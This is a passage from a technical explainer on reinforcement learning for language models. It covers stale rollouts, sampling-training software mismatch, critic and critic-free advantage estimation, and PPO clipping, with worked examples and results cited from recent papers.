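Hou and colleagues used RISE-RL to train Qwen3 models on writing, chat, health and science. It raised average scores over standard rubric training by 1.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. The earlier hint method did worse than standard rubric training, averaging 58.9 against 67.2 for the larger model. This suggests that adding hints isn't enough and that how the policy learns from the hinted responses matters. RISE-RL samples twice as many responses while the hints are in use, so some of its gain could come from the extra computation.

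### Stale rollouts

If sampling and training take turns, the system has to wait for the slowest response in each batch. Many developers run the two at the same time on separate groups of GPUs and periodically copy the new weights to the sampling GPUs. This is faster, but the responses come from an older version of the policy. Researchers call these responses stale and usually measure their age in training updates.

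*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how stale data affects preference-based training. A small policy wrote between 1 and 64 mini-batches of summaries before training on them. PPO's results were similar with 1 and 2 mini-batches but got worse as the number increased further. Online DPO, which samples two new responses, ranks them with a reward model and then applies the DPO loss, was least affected by stale data. Larger policies were also less affected, but larger reward models didn't help. Running sampling and training in parallel made training Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions about 40% faster, with no loss of quality according to GPT-4.

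Most newer measurements come from mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where responses are usually much longer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B learned more slowly early in training when older rollouts were allowed, most clearly at a limit of eight updates. In *GAC* (2026), two methods designed for stale data scored 4 to 5 points below training on fresh rollouts, which reached 53.8%, when staleness was 16. At a staleness of 32, uncorrected GRPO collapsed. But *RLAX* (2025) reports that raising the limit from 16 to 32 in its main experiments left the gain per step about the same and cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds. High staleness did slow learning with a smaller model and only a few samples, so the safe limit depends on the setup.

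Stale rollouts cause trouble partly because the update has to correct for the difference between the old policy and the current one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that this correction gives a few responses extreme weights, so they dominate the update. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, observed that the policy's choices also lose variety faster when the data is staler. The policy then samples fewer new responses for the reward to reinforce.

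Lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, can help prevent collapse. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models with verifiable rewards in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between weight transfers, so doubling the interval roughly halved it. But a lower rate sometimes only delayed collapse. Among the runs that failed, halving the rate roughly doubled the time to failure, so a long period of rising reward doesn't prove that a run is stable.

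Li and colleagues instead tried to reduce the staleness itself. A rollout ages while the policy is writing it and while it waits in a queue for training. A queue longer than the trainer needs makes the data older without making training faster, so their program discards the surplus. The program also gives less weight to age from the writing stage if the policy's probabilities for the text have hardly changed, because simply discarding the oldest rollouts would remove many long responses to hard problems. This method performed as well as alternating between writing and training, and used 47% less GPU time.

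### When sampling and training software disagree

The software that samples responses and the software that trains the policy can give the same token different probabilities, even with the same weights. Each program is optimized for its own job, so the two use different low-level code and add numbers in different orders. Computers round as they add, so a different order can slightly change the total.

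*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured these differences during training on mathematics. They were small on average, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1.0, so one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. In one response, the sampling software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

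To isolate the effect, the researchers built sampling software that exactly reproduces the training software's probabilities. With ordinary sampling software, a 30-billion-parameter model improved at first, but its validation score then fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching software, its score reached 0.534. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that it caused the collapse.

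A common remedy is to recompute the stored log-probabilities with the training software. In *RLAX*, this cut the 95th percentile of the differences from 0.044 to 0.020. In the *Diagnosing* study's GRPO experiments, reward still eventually dropped to almost zero with this remedy. Keeping the sampling software's values also failed, with reward falling to about 0.4, compared with 0.93 for the matching software. These experiments used answers that a program could check, but the mismatch arises before scoring, so preference-based training with the same software would have it too.

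*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found only small differences between training and sampling in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Extreme differences were much more common in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model uses, and the effect grows through later layers. Developers can reduce the mismatch by using more precise arithmetic or by making the training software reuse the sampling software's choice of experts.

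Developers can also correct for the disagreement between the training and sampling software by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by a weight, which is the training software's probability for that token divided by the sampling software's. The exact correction makes updates erratic because a few tokens get very large weights, so developers usually cap the weights or skip those tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues set a tighter cap for tokens to which the training software gives a high probability, because the same underlying disagreement changes the weight less for those tokens. On three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks among the corrections they compared.

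## Estimating an advantage for each token

The reward model gives each response one score, but the training program has to adjust the probability of every token. PPO usually estimates each token's advantage using a value model, which predicts the score from an unfinished response. GRPO and similar methods instead compare complete responses and give every token in a response the same advantage.

### Where the score goes

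PPO adds the response's score to the reward for the last token only and subtracts a KL penalty from the reward for every token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the program computes these rewards once, when it collects the rollout, and holds them fixed during the updates.

A token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. Without a KL penalty, every reward before the last token is zero, so all the tokens have the same return. If a response scores 1.5, the return is 1.5 for both its first and last tokens. To distinguish between tokens, PPO compares the return with the return expected under the policy at each point.

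### Predicting the score of an unfinished response

The value model, or critic, supplies that expectation. At each token it predicts the value of the text so far, which is the average return the policy would get if it continued from there many times. The reward model also reads text and outputs a number, but it scores finished responses and stays frozen during this stage, while the critic keeps training alongside the policy.

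The value depends on the policy as well as the text. "Apple, banana, cherry" has a high value if the policy usually stops there and a lower one if it usually goes on to mention smoothies.

Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions are close to real scores. Lambert notes that the critics for InstructGPT and Tülu 3 both started this way. Starting from the SFT model with a new, random output layer takes less work but makes early training unstable. Some developers also train the critic alone before updating the policy.

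Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the return. Without a KL penalty, every token in a response has the same target, but the critic can still learn different values for different tokens. The same opening leads to different scores in different responses, and the squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average of those scores. If 60% of the responses that begin with "Apple" score 1 and the rest score 0, the best prediction after "Apple" is 0.6. In practice, a long unfinished response almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to generalize from similar text.

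### Carrying the score back

The temporal-difference error measures how much the outlook changed when the policy chose a token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the token's reward, V(sₜ) is the value before the token and V(sₜ₊₁) is the value after it. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but for language models γ is usually 1. The value after the last token is zero because no rewards remain.

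Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines these errors. It starts at the last token, where the advantage equals the error, and works backward:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the later errors reaches earlier tokens.

Suppose the policy answers the fruit prompt with "Apple, tangerine, watermelon" and the response scores 1. Each word counts as one token, commas are ignored, and a fourth token ends the response. There is no KL penalty and γ is 1. The critic predicts 0.5 before the response begins and 0.6 after "Apple". Its prediction falls to 0.2 after "tangerine", because few fruits come later in the alphabet, and rises to 0.7 after "watermelon". It stays below 1 because the policy might still add commentary, which the end token rules out.

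| Token | Value before it | Error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| tangerine | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.4 |
| watermelon | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| (end) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With λ at 0, each token's advantage is its own error, so the update penalizes "tangerine". With λ at 1, the advantage is the sum of the errors from that token to the end. The values in between cancel, leaving the score minus the value before the token. For "tangerine", that is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The update reinforces the token even though it lowered the expected reward, because later tokens happened to make up for it. In this example, the advantage changes sign when λ is about 0.59. Lambert gives 0.95 as a typical setting, which would also reinforce "tangerine".

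This is a mistake for one response, but it averages out over many. If the critic's value of 0.2 after "tangerine" is correct, and every response scores either 0 or 1, the policy recovers and scores 1 in 20% of continuations. With λ at 1, the token's advantage is +0.4 in those continuations and −0.6 in the other 80%. The average is −0.4, the same as with λ at 0.

The choice of λ is therefore a trade-off. When λ is 1, advantages are noisy because they depend on everything that happened later, but a bad critic only adds more noise, since the value before a token doesn't depend on which token the policy picks. When λ is 0, advantages are much less noisy, but the update relies entirely on the critic. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.9 after "tangerine", the update would reinforce the token every time, whatever the final score.

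Response length also matters because, with λ at 0.95, an error 100 tokens later counts for only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its size. The early tokens of a long response therefore get their advantages almost entirely from the critic's predictions rather than from the actual score.

A KL penalty of 0.035 on a token lowers that token's error by 0.035, and GAE passes part of this reduction back to earlier tokens. Many programs then shift and scale the advantages to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch. This keeps the size of the updates steady, but it can also make a small positive advantage negative.

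### Doing without a critic

Critic-free methods sample several responses to the same prompt and use their scores to estimate the policy's average score on that prompt. The leave-one-out method subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Score | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
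|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −1.41 |

The average of this group is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.71, which gives GRPO's advantage of 1.41. Some code calculates the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four, and the advantage is then 1.22.

The two methods give almost identical advantages here, but they treat small differences in score very differently. If the scores were 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00, the leave-one-out advantages would shrink to about ±0.013, while GRPO's would stay at about ±1.4. A gap of 0.01 between reward model scores could easily be noise, and GRPO would train on it as strongly as on a real difference in quality.

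Both methods copy the advantage to every token of the response. As Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) note in *VinePPO*, the leave-one-out average estimates the value only at the start of the response. If the tangerine answer were the best of the four, "tangerine" would get the same 1.33 or 1.41 as "watermelon". But the developer doesn't need to train a critic, which takes about 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

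### How a shared advantage can teach individual tokens

A shared advantage is wrong for many tokens in any one response, but a token that usually leads to worse scores appears more often in responses with negative advantages. In the fruit example, the policy's average score is 0.5 on the prompt and 0.2 after it has written "Apple, tangerine". Over many samples, the advantage on "tangerine" in that position averages about −0.3, so the update makes it less likely. The advantage on "Apple" averages +0.1.

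The pushes on a token cancel if it is equally common in good and bad responses. If all four responses in the table begin with "Apple", the pushes on that word are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which sum to zero. If only the best response stops right after the third fruit, nothing cancels the push of 1.41 on its end token.

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in models trained with GRPO on mathematics and rewarded for correct answers. They compared each token's probability before and after an update. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction from the response's advantage. The proportion of tokens that became more likely was almost the same in correct and incorrect responses. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers trained only on correct responses, so it came from the interaction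 between correct and incorrect ones.

Training on one token changes the probabilities of others because they share the model's weights. To a first approximation, the change in a token's log-probability is a sum over every token in the batch. Each contributes its response's advantage times the overlap between the two tokens' gradients, the directions in which training on them moves the weights. The overlap is large mainly between two occurrences of the same token when the model gave both a low probability. For the output layer, the overlap contains the factor (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the two probabilities. This factor is 0.25 if both are 0.5 and 0.0001 if both are 0.99.

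To check this, the researchers left such tokens out of an update and compared the result with that of a normal update. Including them raised the probability of the matching token in about 75% of cases, versus about 50% for tokens chosen at random.

They also tested whether the tokens that became more likely were better choices. They sampled continuations from just before and just after a token and compared how often the answers were correct. The tokens that GRPO made more likely had higher values than those it made less likely, in both correct and incorrect responses. The gap grew with more responses per prompt and more prompts per batch, as expected if the cancellation depends on having enough examples to compare.

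Putting correct and incorrect responses in separate updates made the trained model worse. Keeping each prompt's responses in the same update, and balancing correct and incorrect ones, raised the average score on six benchmarks from 49.1 to 50.8 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more, from 37.8 to 45.0, but ordinary training had collapsed for that model, so its gain mostly reflects more stable training.

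Like reward model training, cancellation can't separate features that always occur together, such as quality and length. Its arithmetic works for any score, so it should apply to a reward model's scores too, but Cheng and colleagues tested it only with pass-or-fail rewards on mathematics.

### Checking the critic against real continuations

A critic could in principle do better than cancellation by identifying a bad token from a single response. Testing whether it does is fairly easy but takes a lot of computation. Because a language model can continue any unfinished text, researchers can sample many continuations, average their rewards and compare this Monte Carlo estimate with the critic's prediction.

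Kazemnejad and colleagues did this with DeepSeekMath 7B, which they trained with PPO on competition mathematics, rewarding correct final answers. They sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step they examined. Critics in their experiments did well on explained variance, a standard measure, scoring 0.7 to 0.9 out of a perfect 1. But at best about 65% of the DeepSeekMath critic's predictions fell within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo estimate. The researchers then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did so about one time in five, the rate expected by chance.

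A critic can have high explained variance and still fail this test because much of the variation in reward is probably between problems. It can predict many rewards just by recognizing which problems are easy, which is useful for a baseline but doesn't help it compare two ways of continuing the same solution. The critic's errors also grew toward the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorized common openings and couldn't generalize to the more varied text that followed.

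Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with Monte Carlo estimates during training. It samples nine continuations from each reasoning step and gives all the tokens in the step the same advantage. Everything else is the same as in PPO, so differences in the results come from the value estimates. With DeepSeekMath 7B, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third as many updates. Each iteration took up to twice as long, but total training time still fell by about a third. With the smaller RhoMath 1.1B, it needed about a ninth as many updates. Each iteration took up to five times as long, but total training time fell by about two thirds.

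Those savings may not carry over to other setups. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), Monte Carlo rewards for parts of a response ranked first when methods were compared per update but last when they were compared per generated token. Per token, these rewards were 0.45 times as efficient as ordinary GRPO with one continuation at each point, and 0.15 times as efficient with four.

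*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a more basic test of whether the critic could tell if a stretch of reasoning had made success more or less likely. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO on mathematics, then used 128 continuations to estimate the value at each of nine points in a response, from 10% to 90% of the way through. In one solution, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the chance of success by 0.992, while the critic predicted an increase of 0.036.

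Overall, the critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Guessing would get about 50%. Sampling noise in the Monte Carlo estimates pulls the accuracy toward 50% even for a good critic, but it doesn't explain a result below 50%. The test compared points a tenth of a response apart, so it doesn't show how accurate the critic was for single tokens, though a critic that failed over hundreds of tokens is unlikely to do well there.

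PPO can still train a good policy with such a critic because λ is usually close to 1. Wang and colleagues set it to exactly 1, so each advantage was the actual reward minus the critic's prediction, and the critic served only as a baseline. It did no better than the group average that GRPO uses as a baseline. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, PPO averaged 34.6 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 37.5 with the 8-billion-parameter one, while GRPO averaged 35.4 and 38.5.

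### Building a better critic

TPPO, short for Tracking-Value PPO, changes how the critic computes its predictions. When the reward is 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success, and each token multiplies the odds of success by the token's probability in successful continuations divided by its probability in failed ones. In the fruit example, "tangerine" lowered the value from 0.6 to 0.2, which lowered the odds from 1.5 to 0.25. The policy is therefore six times as likely to choose "tangerine" in a continuation that fails as in one that succeeds.

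These factors add together on a logarithmic scale, so TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, keeps a running total and converts the total into a probability. An ordinary critic makes a new prediction at each token that isn't tied to the previous one.

TPPO raised the average benchmark scores from 34.6 to 41.6 and from 37.5 to 45.9, but its critic was only slightly better at predicting the correct direction. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on responses from the same fixed policy, the ordinary critic was correct 50.5% of the time and TPPO's was correct 52.7% of the time. Better credit for individual steps may therefore not be the main reason for the gains.

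Another possible reason is that TPPO's predictions always stay between 0 and 1. An ordinary critic can predict 1.1, which makes even a correct answer look worse than expected. Limiting an ordinary critic to this range, with a matching loss, improved on standard PPO, but TPPO still did better.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic more information instead. A normal critic has to infer both what counts as a correct answer and how the policy is likely to continue. This one also receives other responses to the same prompt, along with their rewards, which indicate which approaches worked. The policy is never given this extra material, so it can run without it after training.

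The critic must not see the rest of the response it is judging or that response's reward. If it does, it can predict the reward exactly, and every advantage becomes zero. Manvi and colleagues trained such a critic to confirm this. Its training loss fell to zero, but its predictions had no correlation with those of their working critic.

They trained the critic on responses from Qwen3-1.7B to mathematics problems, with 32 responses per problem. Its average error relative to Monte Carlo estimates was 0.08 in the first third of a response, 0.12 in the middle and 0.02 at the end. A critic without the extra responses had errors of 0.17, 0.29 and 0.05. This check was small, with 16 responses and eight continuations from each of nine points.

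The more convincing test was to train the policy with λ set to 0, so that the advantages depend entirely on the critic. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.5 | 45.6 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 58.1 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 55.1 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 47.8 |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 57.4 |
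| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 70.3 |

Lowering λ to 0 removed most of the benefit of training with the ordinary critic, but produced the best results in the table with the in-context critic. When λ was 0.99, the two critics gave similar results because the final reward dominated the advantages. These rows are good evidence that the in-context critic's predictions for individual tokens were informative and the ordinary critic's were not.

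The comparison with GRPO is less fair because the critics had already learned from a large set of older responses that GRPO didn't use, although each method trained the policy on 1,024 new responses. The critics also stayed fixed during the policy's short training run. In a longer run, they would need updating as the policy changed. Manvi and colleagues tested only one small model and left other kinds of reward to future work.

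*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) avoids training a large critic in a different way, by reading value estimates from the policy's own activations.

### What is missing for preference rewards

All of these tests used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. There appears to be no comparable test of a critic trained on a reward model's scores. To run one, researchers would only need to sample continuations of a half-written answer, score them with the reward model and compare the average score with the critic's prediction.

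The results could differ in either direction. The critic's task may be easier in chat than in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a long solution that otherwise looks fine. Many chat responses are short, and a rude tone or a wrong format is often visible within a few words. The critic also usually starts as a copy of a model that already scores text for these qualities. But a response can break a ban on commentary at the very end, and a reward model's scores are noisy.

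Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence in *Don't throw away your value model!*. They kept the critic after PPO training and used it to guide the policy as it generated text. Their method, PPO-MCTS, builds a tree of possible continuations before choosing each token. It uses the policy's probabilities to select which branches to explore and the critic's values to evaluate them.

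One of their experiments used a chatbot trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Ordinary sampling from the policy gave an average reward of 1.72. Tree search with the critic raised this to 1.75, while tree search with the reward model gave 1.70. People also preferred the responses from the search more often, by 5 percentage points. But when the researchers dropped the search and used the critic alone to choose among the policy's ten or so most likely tokens, the reward fell to 0.89.

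The small gain from tree search is weak evidence that the critic's values were useful. The drop to 0.89 from choosing tokens by value alone isn't clear evidence against them, because that method ignores the probability the policy gave each token, and unlikely tokens can make the text less fluent.

The critic helped much more in a simpler task, where the policy had to continue negative text in a positive way and the reward came from a sentiment classifier. Search with the critic raised the success rate from 52% to 87%. Oddly, the rate stayed at about 51% when the same critic picked the best of 50 finished continuations. The search result shows that a critic can usefully guide unfinished text when the reward comes from a learned model. But sentiment is much easier to judge than whether a response follows an instruction.

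None of these experiments measured whether the critic assigned credit to the right tokens during training. It remains unclear whether critics trained on preference rewards do this as poorly as those in the mathematics studies.

### A few bits per response

However a program computes its advantages, it receives only one new number about the quality of each response. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses this to estimate how much information reinforcement learning provides. In supervised training, every token is a target, so a longer example contains more information. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, learn from the advantage, which provides roughly the same number of bits for a response of any length. For responses of thousands of tokens, this is about a thousand times less information per token than in supervised training.

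The argument leads to a prediction about LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per response. Even the smallest version of LoRA adds about 3 million trainable parameters to this model, so it should have enough capacity to store everything the model can learn from the run. It did match full training, to within the noise in the results. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a small change to the weights might be enough for other reasons.

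A pass-or-fail reward can provide at most one bit of information. A reward model's score can provide more, up to four bits if it reliably distinguishes 16 levels of quality, but that limit doesn't grow with the length of the response.

A critic doesn't raise this limit. It learns from the scores of other responses, so its token-level advantages apply that information to each token of the current response without adding new judgments of that response.

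Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which is puzzling if the signal is this thin. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, offers an explanation that it labels speculative. Most of the bits in next-token training concern details that don't affect whether the model succeeds at a task, while the few bits in a reward are all about success. As support, the post notes that training a model to imitate its own successful responses works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a target at every token. On this view, a few bits are enough to adjust a model that can already do the task some of the time, but far too few to teach it language from scratch.

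The post assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. If the reward model is biased, some of the few bits of information in each score train the policy toward that bias instead.

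## Limiting each update with the clipped objective

Developers usually make several updates from one batch of responses, and the advantage doesn't limit how far those updates move a token's probability. PPO and GRPO therefore measure how much each token's probability has changed since sampling, and stop pushing it in the same direction once the change passes a limit.

### The probability ratio

The program measures the change as a ratio:

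ratio = token's probability under the current policy / its probability under the policy that sampled it

If the policy gave "cherry" a probability of 0.60 when it generated the response and gives it 0.66 a few updates later, the ratio is 1.1. Each new batch resets the comparison to the policy that generated that batch, whereas the KL penalty uses a frozen reference model.

Multiplying a token's advantage by its ratio corrects for the age of the data. The current policy would choose "cherry" 1.1 times as often as the old one did, so the token counts 1.1 times as much. This is called importance sampling. The trouble is that the product keeps growing as the ratio of a good token grows. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that maximizing it without a constraint would change the policy too much. Their solution was to compute the product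 twice, once with the ratio as it is and once with the ratio held within a range, and to keep the smaller result:

objective = min[ r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ]

Here r is the ratio, A is the advantage and ε is the clip range, often 0.2. At 0.2, the clip function leaves ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 unchanged, raises lower ones to 0.8 and reduces higher ones to 1.2. Training changes the weights to increase the average of the whole expression over the tokens in the batch.

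The table shows what happens to tokens whose ratios have left the range.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Objective (the smaller) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Zero |
| 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | Pushes the probability down |
| 0.7 | +0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Pushes the probability up |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | Zero |

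At a ratio of 1.3 with a positive advantage, the objective stays at 0.60 even if the probability rises further, so the token has no effect on the update. The token also has no effect at a ratio of 0.7 with a negative advantage, where the probability has already dropped by 30%. In the other two cases, the probability has moved the wrong way, which can happen because all tokens share the same weights. Taking the smaller product keeps the gradient, so training can still correct the mistake.

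Clipping removes the gradient that would move a token's ratio further past the limit, but it doesn't cap the ratio. A token at a ratio of 1.19 still gets its full gradient, and one large step could take it to 1.5. Its gradient is then zero, so the clipped objective doesn't bring the ratio back, and updates from other tokens can move it even further.

### The first update after sampling

Immediately after sampling, the current policy and the old one are the same. Every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing on the first update. It can act only from the second update onward, and a developer who makes one update per batch never uses it at all. (A mismatch between the sampling and training software can move some ratios away from 1 even at the start.)

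The ratios can move away from 1 even when each response is used only once. As Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, some programs split a batch into mini-batches and update the policy after each one. By the second mini-batch, the policy has already changed.

Sampling a new batch for every update removes the problem of old data, but training can still fail. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and used a program to check the answers. With one GRPO update per batch, the reward rose and then collapsed. Adding a small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

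Zhang and colleagues' alternative, likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), skips any response whose tokens have an average probability above about 0.86 under the current policy. Training with LGPO stayed stable for the same 800 steps. They conclude that the missing limit caused the collapse. But their filter also stops training from reinforcing answers that are already very likely under the policy, which might help for other reasons.

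### How often clipping acts in preference training

Schulman and colleagues developed PPO for games and simulated robots, where clipping made a large difference. They compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version that clipped at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with no limit averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended far below the random policy.

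Those policies were small networks that started from scratch, while preference training starts from a language model that already writes sensible answers. In 2024, *Back to Basics* tested whether clipping still mattered in that setting. The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and trained both it and Llama-7B to be helpful and harmless in conversation. All the rewards came from reward models.

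On average, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in each batch. Turning it off did not meaningfully change the reward during training. The researchers then removed the ratio as well and set λ to 1, which turned PPO into a plain policy gradient, and the reward rose slightly. They attribute these results to the model's pretraining and fine-tuning, which concentrate its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the policy changes slowly and large, destructive updates are rare.

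They also compared complete methods by having GPT-4 judge each model's responses against the human-written summaries or the preferred responses in the data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient with a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
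| Whole response as one action, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Leave-one-out, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Every simpler policy gradient beat PPO, but clipping is unlikely to be the main reason, since removing it had little effect. The choice of λ probably mattered more, because PPO's reward fell steadily as the researchers lowered λ from 1 to 0. The 20-point gap between PPO and the plain policy gradient on the Llama conversations looks unusual. PPO's responses there averaged 17 tokens, compared with 39 for the plain policy gradient, so the PPO run may have gone badly.

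*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) also reports that clipping almost never took effect, because ratios stayed mostly between 0.95 and 1.05 throughout preference training. It attributes this to small learning rates and the KL penalty.

Clipping rates from different programs aren't always comparable. The example code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts every token whose ratio is outside the range, whatever the sign of its advantage. By that rule, all four cases in the first table would count as clipped, though only two lose their gradient.

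### Replacing the limit with a penalty

Çağatan and colleagues found that the type of limit can matter in preference training. They replaced clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from 1:

objective = r × A − (|A| / 2ε) × (r − 1)²

For a positive advantage and ε of 0.2, this objective is highest at a ratio of 1.2. At 1.1, its gradient with respect to the ratio is half what it would be without the penalty. At 1.3, the gradient is negative and lowers the token's probability, whereas a clipped objective would have a gradient of zero for that token.

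Both runs trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model, using leave-one-out advantages and the default settings of an open-source training program. Only the objective differed.

| Test | SFT model | Clipped objective | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
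| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| Average of six general tests | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

With clipping, responses grew longer as the reward rose, which explains why the raw AlpacaEval score improved so much more than the length-controlled one. The share of clipped tokens also increased during training, which an average clipping rate can hide. The penalty kept response length stable and preserved more of the model's general abilities.

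Both runs left the model worse at following IFEval's explicit instructions than it was after SFT, though the decline was smaller with the penalty. This fits the earlier finding that reward models' scores often don't reflect whether a response meets each constraint.

Every run in the experiment limited its updates in some way, so the results don't contradict *Back to Basics*. They also can't show that clipping itself was the problem. The penalty weakens every update that moves a ratio away from 1, even inside the allowed range, so a clipped run with a lower learning rate might have had some of the same benefits.

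The results from RLVR are less favorable to removing the limit. When Zhang and colleagues made two GRPO updates per batch on Countdown, removing clipping made training unstable. Removing it did no harm within 300 steps in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. They attribute this to the version's smaller updates.

Clipping can fail to keep training stable when each batch is reused many times. In Çağatan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and had collapsed in most setups by 16. With the quadratic penalty, training usually stayed stable for more passes. Final accuracy was mostly similar, though GRPO did better on grade-school problems with two of the three base model sizes.

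### Rare and common tokens

The ratio measures relative change, so clipping takes effect after a much smaller change in probability for rare tokens than for common ones. If a token with a positive advantage goes from 0.001 to 0.002, its ratio is 2 and PPO stops reinforcing it, although its probability has risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Another such token that goes from 0.90 to 0.99 gains nine percentage points, but its ratio is only 1.1, so PPO keeps reinforcing it. A token that starts above about 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability can't exceed 1.

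Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that clipping is a poor fit for language models, whose vocabularies contain many rare tokens. In the theory behind PPO, each update should stay within a trust region, which limits the change in all the next-token probabilities together. PPO estimates that change from only the token that the policy sampled. As a result, clipping can be too strict for rare tokens, which slows learning, and too lenient for common ones, which risks instability. For example, if a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is just inside the range that PPO leaves unclipped.

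Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics and recorded which tokens were clipped at step 50. Among tokens with positive advantages, the 50 most frequently clipped included numbers, mathematical symbols and words that organize reasoning, such as "Wait", "Next" and "Since". For negative advantages, the list included "However", "Thus" and "Wait", along with many ordinary words and punctuation. They conclude that clipping blocks learning on tokens important for reasoning. However, the lists rank tokens by raw counts, so words and symbols common in mathematical solutions would rank highly even if tokens were clipped at random.

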